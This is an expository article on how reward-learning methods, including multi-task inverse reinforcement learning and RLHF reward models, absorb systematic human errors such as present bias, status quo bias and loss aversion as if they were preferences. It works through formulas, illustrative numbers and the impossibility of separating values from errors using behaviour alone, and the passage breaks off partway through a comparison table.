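# How systematic human errors get learned as preferences across many tasks

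## Background: inferring what people want from what they do

Designers of AI systems often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do, so they have the system learn it from what people do or which of two outputs they pick. This works to the extent that people's behaviour reflects what they want. But people also make mistakes, and some are systematic, meaning that the same person repeats them and many people share them. A system that interprets a systematic mistake as a preference will act on that false preference. If it also applies what it learned in one task to the next, it will predict the same preference there.

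Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would conclude that the student wanted to submit but underestimated how long writing takes, a common error called the planning fallacy. Yet the student's actions would also make sense if the student enjoyed long nights of writing and cared little about the deadline. A system that assumed a misjudgement would suggest starting earlier next time, while one that assumed a taste for night work might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again, as Shah and colleagues suggest half in jest.

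Some vocabulary keeps the two stories apart. The student is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour serves as evidence. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it is the learning system's representation of what the demonstrator values. The planner is the procedure by which the demonstrator turns those values into actions, with all its flaws: bad estimates, forgetfulness, weak will. Shah and colleagues write the planner as a function $D$ that takes a description of the situation, $w$, and a reward function, $r$, and returns a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state:

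$$\pi = D(w, r)$$

The learner observes only the student's policy $\pi$, or samples from it, and two different pairs of reward $r$ and decision process $D$ could produce the same $\pi$. The student may have misjudged how long the work would take, in which case $r$ ranks submission highly and $D$ contains a poor estimate of time. Or the student may like working at night, in which case $D$ is sound and $r$ is unusual.

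Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function $r$ from observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. For each candidate reward function, the learner predicts how someone with those values would act, and it keeps the candidates whose predictions match the observed actions. To make these predictions, the learner has to assume a planner, which is a way of turning a reward function into actions. If it assumes a flawless planner, the reward function alone has to account for every detour the demonstrator takes.

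Preference-based training asks less of people, who only have to pick the better of two outputs. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and use them to train a reward model, often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This method has a version of the student's problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure. A rater may favour a confident answer that happens to be false,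 and developers can't tell from the comparison alone whether the rater likes confidence or missed the error.

### The noisy-rationality formula

Nobody chooses perfectly, so most methods allow for slips. The standard allowance is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often than worse ones, and their departures from the best option are random. If a person picks from a set of options $C$, the probability of picking option $c$ is

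$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many kinds of behaviour fit this one formula. A demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it on. For step-by-step behaviour, the formula applies to single actions, with $r(c)$ replaced by $Q(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.

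For a comparison between two options A and B, the formula shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which economists call the binary logit. Most reward models rest on it. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show that the formula follows if the person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. The formula depends only on the difference in reward, so comparisons can never reveal a reward's absolute level, as Liu and colleagues stress.

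The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$, the person is equally likely to pick either one. If A is worth one unit more than B, the person picks A 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$, approaching 100% as $\beta$ grows. Because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, doubling one has the same effect on choices as doubling the other. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) therefore mostly omits $\beta$ and uses the scale of the reward to represent how reliably the person chooses.

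Knox and colleagues questioned a different assumption, about what people compare when they judge short clips of behaviour. Under the standard model, raters add up the reward inside each clip. In one of their clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it; in another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from good decisions, and found that this predicted real raters' choices better. This kind of mismatch, between the learner's model of how people choose and how they actually choose, is called misspecification.

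### Why random slips wash out and systematic errors do not

Suppose that on any given evening the student values writing one unit more than taking the evening off, and that $\beta$ is 1. The formula gives a 73% chance of writing, or about 731 evenings of writing and 269 off in every 1,000. A learner with the right formula can recover the true difference in reward, despite the 269 lapses, by taking the natural logarithm of 731/269, which is 1.0. With 100 evenings the estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.2, and with 10,000 by about 0.02.

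Suppose there is also a constant pull of two units towards the evening off, because rest is available tonight and the finished paper is not. The student still values writing more, by one unit, and would say so the next morning. But the choice follows $1 - 2 = -1$, and the chance of writing drops to 27%. The learner computes the logarithm of 269/731, gets −1.0, and infers that the student prefers evenings off. After 10,000 evenings, the estimate is still two units wrong, but the learner assigns it far less uncertainty.

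This is a systematic error, meaning that it departs from what a person's own values recommend in a predictable direction and does not average out. Adding more students does not cancel it if they all err in the same direction, and adding more tasks does not cancel it if the error occurs in each. A learner that pools earlier tasks to form an expectation about the next one will build the error into that expectation.

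Assuming a less rational student would not help the learner in this example, because no positive value of $\beta$ changes the sign of the inferred reward difference. Log-odds of −1 imply a difference of −2 if $\beta$ is 0.5, and of −0.5 if $\beta$ is 2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same in a more general setting, where an expert whose $\beta$ differs from the one the learner assumes looks just like an expert with a rescaled reward. In simulations from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), fitting $\beta$ to the person had some benefit, but a fitted $\beta$ could not always reproduce systematically biased behaviour.

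Noisy rationality assumes that a person's errors are independent, but real people are consistent, through habit or a fixed false belief. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes route A to work four days running although route B is better. If the learner already knows the commuter's reward function, noisy rationality treats each day as a separate mistake and still predicts route B on the fifth day. Without that knowledge, a preference for route A becomes the better explanation, because four independent mistakes in the same direction are unlikely. Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the randomness to a person's whole way of acting, so that one detour makes the next more likely.

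The standard formula is odd even as an account of human error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes in exactly the proportions the formula gives. The student with the missed deadline goes wrong earlier, when estimating what the options are worth.

### Three recurring examples

Present bias is extra weight on the immediate present. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the form that economists mostly use, the beta-delta form. A person at time $t$ values a stream of satisfactions $u$ as

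$$U_t = u_t + \beta_{\text{now}} \left( \delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots \right)$$

Here $\delta$ measures ordinary patience, and $\beta_{\text{now}}$, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, reduces the value of everything that comes later. (It is unrelated to the rationality parameter $\beta$.) Suppose someone can choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, with $\beta_{\text{now}} = 0.9$, $\delta$ close to 1, and satisfaction measured in dollars. Both payments are in the future, so they are worth about 90 and 99, and the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is immediate and counts in full, while the $110 still counts as about 99. The person now takes the $100, even though the amounts and dates have not changed. Money keeps the example simple, but O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that it is a poor test of present bias because someone who can borrow or save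 need not spend a payment on the day it arrives.

A short planning horizon, or myopia, differs from present bias. A person who looks exactly one week ahead doesn't consider either payment a month in advance. When the earlier payment comes due, both fall within the week, so the person waits for the $110. Shah and colleagues show the contrast with simulated walkers on a grid. The myopic walker goes to a small nearby reward because the large one is beyond its planning horizon. A naive present-biased walker sets out for the large reward but gives in to the small one on the way, because it does not foresee the temptation. A sophisticated one foresees it and takes a longer route around it.

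The difference can reverse what a learner infers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a similar grid, in which a diner ends up at a donut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. A model that allows only random slips infers that the diner prefers donuts. The paper's model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is only a little better than even, which seems about right for three trips.

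Status quo bias is a tendency to keep the current or default option more often than its merits explain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested it by giving students the same decision in different wordings. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and must choose how to invest it. When the inheritance was cash and there were three options, 25% chose shares in a high-risk company. When the uncle had already put much of the money into that company, and switching cost almost nothing, 50% kept it there. When the money was in one of the other investments, 21% moved it to the high-risk company. The groups were small (the 50% is nine of 18 students), and the moderate-risk company in the same question was chosen only slightly more often when it was the status quo.

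The third example is inconsistent risk attitudes. In the textbook account a person attaches a value to each level of wealth and weights it by its probability. Prospect theory, as Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set it out, changes both parts. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and losses count for more:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

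They also replace a probability $p$ by a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median $\lambda$ of 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students. This is loss aversion: a loss weighs a little over twice as much as an equal gain. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88, and $\gamma$ for gains was 0.61. With that $\gamma$, a 10% chance counts as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%. The students valued a 10% chance of winning $50 at $9, although it pays $5 on average, and a 90% chance at $37, although it pays $45 on average. They sought risk in the first gamble and avoided it in the second, and the pattern reversed for losses. A learner that tries to infer one stable attitude to risk will therefore get a different answer depending on which gambles it observes.

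### A value or a mistake?

All three patterns are regular enough to predict, but that does not settle whether they are errors. Keeping an old investment may spare someone a decision they would hate making, and a loss may really hurt more than an equal gain pleases. This leaves the question of when a regular pattern in choices reflects a value rather than a mistake.

Judging a person's choices to be mistaken requires a normative assumption, a standard that does not come from the choices. *Human irrationality* (2021), for example, models loss aversion as a flaw in planning, where the person plans with a distorted reward $f(r)$ instead of the true reward $r$. A person with that flaw behaves exactly like a flawless planner whose true reward is $f(r)$.

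For present bias, O'Donoghue and Rabin propose judging choices by long-run utility, which is what the person would want from a distance, with $\beta_{\text{now}}$ set to 1. They concede that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but they expect this one to prevail. It fits the student well but doesn't cover loss aversion or inherited shares. A broader standard is what people endorse once they see the pattern in their own choices and have time to think about it. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. By that person's own standard, the smoking is an error even though it is regular. In a milder case, those of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students who noticed that the wording made one option the status quo said that this should not make much difference.

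Reflection is an imperfect test of what people value. People reflect badly when they are tired or when someone is steering them, and they may not recognise the pattern as theirs. In the discussions after the experiment, most of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students accepted that the bias existed but were somewhat doubtful that they had shown it themselves. By the same standard, someone who understands that they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, and wants to keep doing so, has a value, even if a textbook lists it as a bias.

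## Theory: how a prior pooled across tasks absorbs a shared error

A learner that assumes human errors are random mistakes a systematic error for a preference. If it learns each task separately, the mistake affects only that task. But many methods, for good reasons, apply what they learned in earlier tasks to new ones.

### Why learners pool

Behaviour in one task is seldom enough to identify the reward function. Gleave and Habryka (2018) point out in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. That case is extreme, but Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) stress in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in any single task, infinitely many reward functions lead to exactly the behaviour the learner observed.

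More demonstrations would rule out some of the candidate reward functions, but people can give only a limited number. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, studied patients with spinal cord injuries who shifted their weight in directions a physician called out. Their model of the task had 80,000 states, and no patient can follow the same instruction thousands of times.

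So the learner needs a prior, meaning an expectation about rewards that it holds before seeing the new demonstrations. Choosing one by hand is risky. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that the most popular reward prior in the literature is biased. The learner can instead build a pooled prior from the demonstrations of earlier tasks. If people walked around the lava in twenty mazes, the learner can expect them to dislike lava in the next one.

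### What each design treats as common to all tasks

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each task has its own reward function, drawn from one unknown distribution that all the tasks share. The learner samples many candidate distributions, and from each it samples a reward function and a reliability parameter for every task. It then computes how a noisily rational person with those rewards and that reliability would act, and gives more weight to the candidates that make the observed actions likely. In simulations, the method's advantage over copying the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks.

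The paper's introduction mentions experts with "different preferences and biases", but this model represents only their preferences and reliability. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the noisy-rationality formula hard to justify, and they offer a second model that assumes only that demonstrators fall short of the best result by a limited amount. If people err systematically but stay within that limit, the second model keeps the true reward function among the candidates, though it gives no grounds for choosing that function over the others within the same limit.

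Gleave and Habryka use a simpler link between tasks. They assume that the reward weights $\theta_i$ of most tasks lie close to the average $\bar\theta$ over all tasks, and they add a penalty for straying from it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

This amounts to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on the average. The test used a small grid world with three tasks, whose reward functions gave the same values to dirt, grass and lava but different values to gold and silver. Two tasks came with 1,000 demonstrations each. For the third, the method needed two demonstrations to find near-optimal behaviour, while a learner without pooling needed 50 or more.

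Li and Burdick assume that each demonstrator has their own baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible to suit each task. For humans, they describe this baseline as "innate state preferences". Sharing the baseline between tasks made the learned rewards considerably more accurate on simulated hilly terrain. But if a person has the same bad habit in every task, this design will classify the habit as innate.

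Amin and colleagues split the reward into $\theta_* + R$. $R$ is the known reward for the task, such as getting coffee or driving to work. $\theta_*$ is an unknown intrinsic reward that never changes and covers things like health, money and moral principles. In each task, the learner proposes a way of acting, and the human corrects it if it is clearly worse than what they would have done. After each correction, the learner discards the candidates for $\theta_*$ that rate the demonstrated choice too low. With $d$ components in the reward and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$.

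That guarantee assumes that the human behaves optimally. If the human errs, the true $\theta_*$ can be among the discarded candidates. The paper also has a faster method for a learner that can choose its own tasks, which a shared error can mislead. In a small example, the person either stays in a state or moves to a reference state worth zero, and the learner varies the known reward $R$ for staying. A person without errors stays whenever $\theta_* + R$ is at least zero, so the learner can find $\theta_*$ by repeatedly halving the range from −1 to 1. If $\theta_*$ is 0.2 but status quo bias makes the person act as if staying were worth 0.4 more, the search closes in on 0.6, and after ten tasks the remaining range is 0.002 wide.

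Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, also assume a known task reward. They learn a separate "common-sense" reward for how to behave while doing any task, such as handling things carefully or not wasting electricity. They train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learning agent's, and all tasks share the part of the network that represents common sense. In tests with a simulated robot arm, common sense meant moving at a certain speed or using a certain amount of effort. For speed, the learned reward's correlation with the true common-sense reward was only 0.18 when it was learned from one task, but 0.88 when it was learned from many, even in a task left out of training.

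Glazer and colleagues argue that training on many tasks keeps the reward from picking up spurious correlations and behaviour specific to one task. It should also keep out errors specific to one task. But it doesn't keep out an error that people make in every task, because it only excludes patterns that don't recur across tasks. If the experts had moved slowly out of habit, the learned reward would have been the same as if they had valued moving slowly.

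### Learning a starting point: the MandRIL algorithm

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not write down what the tasks have in common. Their algorithm, MandRIL, learns initial settings $\theta$ for a reward network, from which it can adapt to a new task quickly. It goes through these steps:

1. Pick a batch of training tasks and take a few demonstrations from each.
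2. Compute how often a noisily rational agent would visit each state under the current reward, and compare this with how often the demonstrators did.
3. Adjust the reward network for each task, raising the reward of states that demonstrators visited more often than predicted. In symbols, $\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$, where $L$ measures how badly the reward predicts the demonstrations and $\alpha$ is the step size.
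4. Test each adjusted network $\phi_i$ on other demonstrations of the same task.
5. Change the starting point $\theta$ so that the adjusted networks would have done better on those tests, then go back to step 1.
6. In a new task, start from the final $\theta$ and repeat the adjustment of step 3 on the few demonstrations available. Results kept improving with up to 20 such adjustments.

Xu and colleagues gave the algorithm five demonstrations of each new task in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or carry it to another room. In familiar houses, the agent succeeded at 77.3% of new tasks with the learned reward, compared with 65.4% when it learned each task from scratch. A simpler form of pooling, which looks for one reward that suits all training tasks and then fine-tunes it, did worse than no pooling, at 60.8%.

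The test in step 4 does not protect against a shared error, because the test demonstrations come from people who make the same mistake as before. A starting point that already reflects the mistake therefore scores better than one that does not.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that, in a linear model with squared error, taking a few adjustment steps from the starting point $\theta$ gives exactly the same estimate as a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks.

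### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly change how tasks share information. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) deals with very large groups of agents. Its tasks all have the same reward function and differ only in a hidden variable, which the learner infers from the demonstration. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) trains one network to recognise expert behaviour across related tasks, then uses the network's output as part of the reward in a new task. Its agents succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task.

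In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe each person's behaviour as a mixture of a few patterns common to everyone. This lets the method fill gaps in the data. If a commuter never appeared in part of the network, the method estimates the commuter's rewards there from people who did. In a simulated recommender system with 128 users, estimates for situations in which a user had never appeared correlated with the truth at 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a similar method that treated users separately. All the simulated users were noisily rational. With real people, the same gap-filling could attribute to someone a mistake that only other people had made. Tran and colleagues list validation on real behavioural data as an open problem.

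For language models, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a task. A user's reward model is a weighted sum of base reward functions:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $w_{i,k}$ the weight that user $i$ gives to base function $\phi_k$. All users share the base functions and the initial weights, and the method adjusts the weights for a new user based on a few comparisons. If most users favour confident answers because they miss the errors in them, the initial weights will favour confidence, and a new user will have only those few comparisons to correct them. But the method gives extra influence to users whose preferences are hard to learn, who might include people who don't make the common mistake.

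### A Gaussian illustration

This illustration uses invented numbers but has the structure of Gleave and Habryka's prior. Suppose a learner observes people deciding whether to keep or replace things like a phone contract or a bank account, and estimates how much they value staying with what they have. Staying has some real value because it saves trouble. This value averages 1.0 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.5, since changing banks is more trouble than changing a phone contract. Everyone also has a status quo bias that adds 0.4 to the apparent value of staying in every task.

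The learner gets one demonstration per task, which it turns into a noisy reading $y_i$:

$$y_i = w_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the true value of staying in task $i$, $b = 0.4$ is the shared error, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0. The learner has no term for $b$ and treats $y_i$ as a measurement of $w_i$ alone.

As tasks accumulate, the average reading tends to 1.4. Its standard error after $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{(0.5^2 + 1.0^2)/n}$, which is about 0.35 for 10 tasks and 0.035 for 1,000. The true average of 1.0 is about one standard error away after 10 tasks, so the learner still assigns it a reasonable probability. By 1,000 tasks it is about eleven standard errors away, and the learner assigns it almost none.

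Now the learner meets a new task in which the true value of staying is 1.0. Suppose that the person makes no error this time, perhaps because an adviser went through the options with them. The learner combines its pooled prior with the average $\bar y$ of $n$ new demonstrations:

$$\hat w = \frac{4 \times 1.4 + n\,\bar y}{4 + n}$$

The prior has as much weight as four demonstrations, because the noise in one demonstration has four times the variance of the spread between tasks. One error-free demonstration with a reading of 1.0 gives an estimate of 1.32. Sixteen of them bring it down to 1.08, which removes most of the error, but a pooled prior is meant for cases where the learner gets fewer demonstrations than that. If the new demonstrations contain the usual error, the estimate stays at 1.4 no matter how many there are.

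This matters once the learner acts for someone. Suppose switching to a new bank would save the person money worth 1.3 on the same scale. They would be 0.3 better off, but a learner that values staying at 1.4 will advise against switching.

### The data fix only the sum

Adding a term for a suspected error, and letting the learner estimate it along with the average value, doesn't help much in this model. The readings depend on the average value $\mu$ and the error $b$ only through their sum, $\mu + b$. An average value of 1.4 with no error therefore predicts the same choices as an average value of 1.0 with an error of 0.4.

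What decides between them is what the learner assumed at the start. Suppose it expected a value of 1.0 and an error of 0, and was equally unsure about each, meaning that the two had equal prior variances. The data then show 0.4 more than expected, and the learner divides this surplus equally, settling on a value of 1.2 and an error of 0.2. In general, the share of the surplus that goes to value is

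$$\frac{v_\mu}{v_\mu + v_b}$$

where $v_\mu$ and $v_b$ are the prior variances of value and error. The number of tasks does not appear in this formula, so more tasks never change the split. A learner that assumes no shared error has set $v_b$ to zero, and it assigns the whole surplus to value. This was the learner that ended up at 1.4.

Adding the error term does make the learner represent its uncertainty more accurately. If value and error both start with a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner's uncertainty about value never falls below 0.35, however many tasks it learns from. The overconfident learner reached that level after ten tasks. The problem extends beyond Gaussian models, because a general impossibility result covers any attempt to separate values from errors using behaviour alone.

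Engineers have the same trouble when they calibrate a computer model of a physical system, because they must estimate physical quantities with a model that is slightly wrong. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) demonstrates that if they ignore the model's flaws, more data makes them more confident in values that may be biased. The standard remedy is a flexible correction term, but *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) reports earlier work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan in which the estimates remained biased unless the modeller knew the form of the flaw beforehand. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that a correction term can repair a model's predictions, but that repairing the estimates of the underlying quantities is much harder.

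That rule also applies to people. The learner that settled on 1.4 predicts their choices very well, so testing it on new choices would not reveal a problem.

### What each bias becomes in the learned reward

The form of the error depends on the bias and on what the reward function can express. The calculations below are again illustrations.

Status quo bias is learned as a bonus for whatever option is currently in place. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question, making the high-risk company the status quo tripled the odds that a student chose it, from 1:3 to 1:1. Under the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$, tripling the odds takes a bonus of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 units of reward. If an energy company moved its customers to a worse tariff, an assistant whose reward function included this bonus would now favour the worse tariff. A reward function that cannot represent "currently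 in place" would have to attach the bonus to another feature that existing options share, such as a familiar brand.

A learner can mistake present bias for too little concern about late outcomes. Suppose a person with $\beta_{\text{now}} = 0.9$ and hardly any ordinary impatience chooses between something pleasant tonight and a benefit worth 100 tomorrow. The person acts as if the benefit were worth 90. If the learner has a fixed discount rate, it underestimates by 10% how much the person cares about such benefits. If it fits the discount rate instead, the error can be far larger. It infers that value shrinks by 10% per day, so it values the same benefit 30 days away at $100 \times 0.9^{30}$, or about 4. The person would still treat that benefit as worth about 90, because present bias applies the reduction only once.

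A learner that has no concept of a reference point can mistake loss aversion for a dislike of variance. Suppose losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and, for simplicity, that value is otherwise proportional to money. Someone offered a coin flip to win or lose $10 would want about $3.85 extra to accept it. The variance of the bet is 100, so the learner can explain this with a penalty of $0.0385 per unit of variance. For a $100 flip, the person would want about $38.50 extra, but the variance is now 10,000, so the learner predicts that they would want $385, even though they could lose at most $100. This applies to bets that mix gains and losses. From long shots, which the students Tversky and Kahneman studied overvalued, the learner would instead infer a taste for variance.

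### When pooling helps

Pooling across tasks removes errors that differ from task to task. If the bias in the illustration were +0.4 in half the tasks and −0.4 in the other half, the pooled average would tend to the correct 1.0. The learner would only overestimate how much values vary between tasks, and so give its prior slightly less weight. Pooling across people likewise removes errors that differ between people. Li and Burdick's method combines the tasks of one person, so it can average out one-off misjudgements but not that person's habits. Cai and colleagues combine data from different users, which can average out individual habits but not the mistakes that most users make.

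Sorting people into groups is a partial remedy. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) warns that one reward fitted to a mixed pool is an average that represents nobody, and its method infers the number of demonstrator types from the data. This would separate people who make a mistake from people who do not, if the data include both, but the learner still would not know which group was mistaken.

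Another option is to let the error differ between sets of data while the reward stays the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects some demonstrations without guidance and others after directing the person's attention to features they had neglected. It then fits one reward function to all the demonstrations, with separate reliability parameters for the two sets.

Pooling also helps when rewards vary across tasks in a known way and the planner stays fixed, because the planner is then what the tasks have in common. Suppose a delayed payment ranges from $10 to $100 across tasks, and a present-biased person always acts as if it were 10% smaller. The gap between the payment and the value the person acts on grows from $1 to $10. Amin and colleagues assume a fixed intrinsic reward, which cannot reproduce a gap that grows with the payment, so the bias shows up as a poor fit. A constant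 pull towards staying put cannot be detected this way, because it looks the same as a constant reward. But if the learner knew the true value of staying in 100 tasks from another source, it could subtract these values from its readings and estimate the pull with a standard error of 0.1. Shah and colleagues have tried pooling the planner in this way.

Varying the setting while keeping the reward fixed is less useful against shared errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses the settings in which an expert demonstrates so that the learned reward will also hold in unseen settings. This rules out many false rewards, but it would not rule out one that includes a constant bonus for staying put, because the biased person acts on that bonus in every setting.

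### Why pooling can still lower total error

Even with a shared error, pooling often gives better estimates than using the new demonstration alone. If the new demonstration in the illustration contains the usual error of 0.4, a learner without pooling has one noisy reading, and its average squared error is $0.4^2 + 1.0^2 = 1.16$. A prior pooled from many tasks keeps the error of 0.4 but removes most of the noise, which lowers the average squared error to 0.36. Pooling does not cause the bias in this case, since a learner that used only the new demonstration would have it too.

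If the new demonstrations are free of error, pooling does bring in a bias that they lack. It still wins on average as long as

$$b^2 < \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\tau$ is the spread between tasks, $\sigma$ the noise per demonstration and $n$ the number of new demonstrations. With the numbers used here, $b = 0.4$ is below $\tau = 0.5$, so pooling wins for any $n$. A shared error of 0.8 would reverse this from three demonstrations onwards.

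Average squared error does not show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, though. Suppose the learner makes recommendations in 100 new tasks, with one error-free demonstration in each. Without pooling, it overestimates the value of staying in some tasks and underestimates it in others, and the average over all 100 is typically within 0.1 of the truth. With pooling, the individual estimates are closer to the truth, so each person gets somewhat better advice. But the estimates are on average 0.32 too high, so the advice across the population is biased towards keeping what people already have.

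## Theory: why behaviour alone cannot separate error from preference

In the illustration with phone contracts and bank accounts, people's choices determined only the sum of a value and an error, and a thousand tasks separated the two no better than ten did. In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the most favourable case for a learner. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out every practical difficulty, but he thought it was still wide open.

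The table predicts the person perfectly, but a system that followed it would repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He saw no ordinary way to learn such a model, because developers normally judge models by predictive accuracy, which doesn't show which behaviour to keep and which to drop. He also doubted that there is a right answer to find. He thought any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

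### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. As before, a planner $D$ turns a reward function $r$ into a policy $\pi$. The learner knows the environment and the whole policy, so watching the person any longer would teach it nothing. A pair $(D, r)$ is compatible with the policy if $D(r) = \pi$, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs. The first theorem is that compatibility does not restrict the reward function at all:

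$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } r, \text{ there is a } D \text{ such that } D(r) = \pi$$

To prove this, let $D$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $D$ also returns $\pi$ for $r$. So the student who missed the deadline may have wanted to submit, may have wanted to miss it, or may have cared only about something unrelated and been very bad at acting on it.

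In probabilistic terms, the learner needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward function, and that depends on the planner:

$$P(\pi \mid r) = \sum_{D} P(\pi \mid r, D)\, P(D)$$

Without a prior over planners, $P(D)$, the learner cannot compute this. Noisy rationality is one such prior, which puts all its weight on a single kind of planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that any method that uses behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

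They also ask how badly an assistant could serve someone whose reward function it does not know. The measure is regret, the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total that the assistant's policy $\pi$ achieves:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, r) = V^*_r - V^{\pi}_r$$

A result by Everitt and colleagues from 2017, about agents that observe corrupted rewards, carries over to this setting. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The reason is that $r$ and its negative are both still candidates. If the assistant does well under one, it does badly under the other, and its two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies:

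$$\text{Reg}(\pi, r) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -r) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_r - \min_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_r$$

At least one of the two regrets must be half of this gap or more. Suppose the assistant chooses between two options worth 1 and −1 and does not know which is which. Choosing the worse one gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

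### Three explanations that fit everyone

Some compatible pairs fit any policy and explain nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate. For example, a customer who could switch to a better bank account might keep the current one. The first row of the table gives an ordinary explanation, with invented numbers. Switching would make the customer 0.3 better off, but status quo bias adds 0.4 to the appeal of keeping the account. The other rows show the three degenerate pairs.

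| Explanation | Reward for keeping | Reward for switching | How the planner chooses | Best help for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | 0 | 0.3 | Adds 0.4 to the current option, then takes the higher | Switch |
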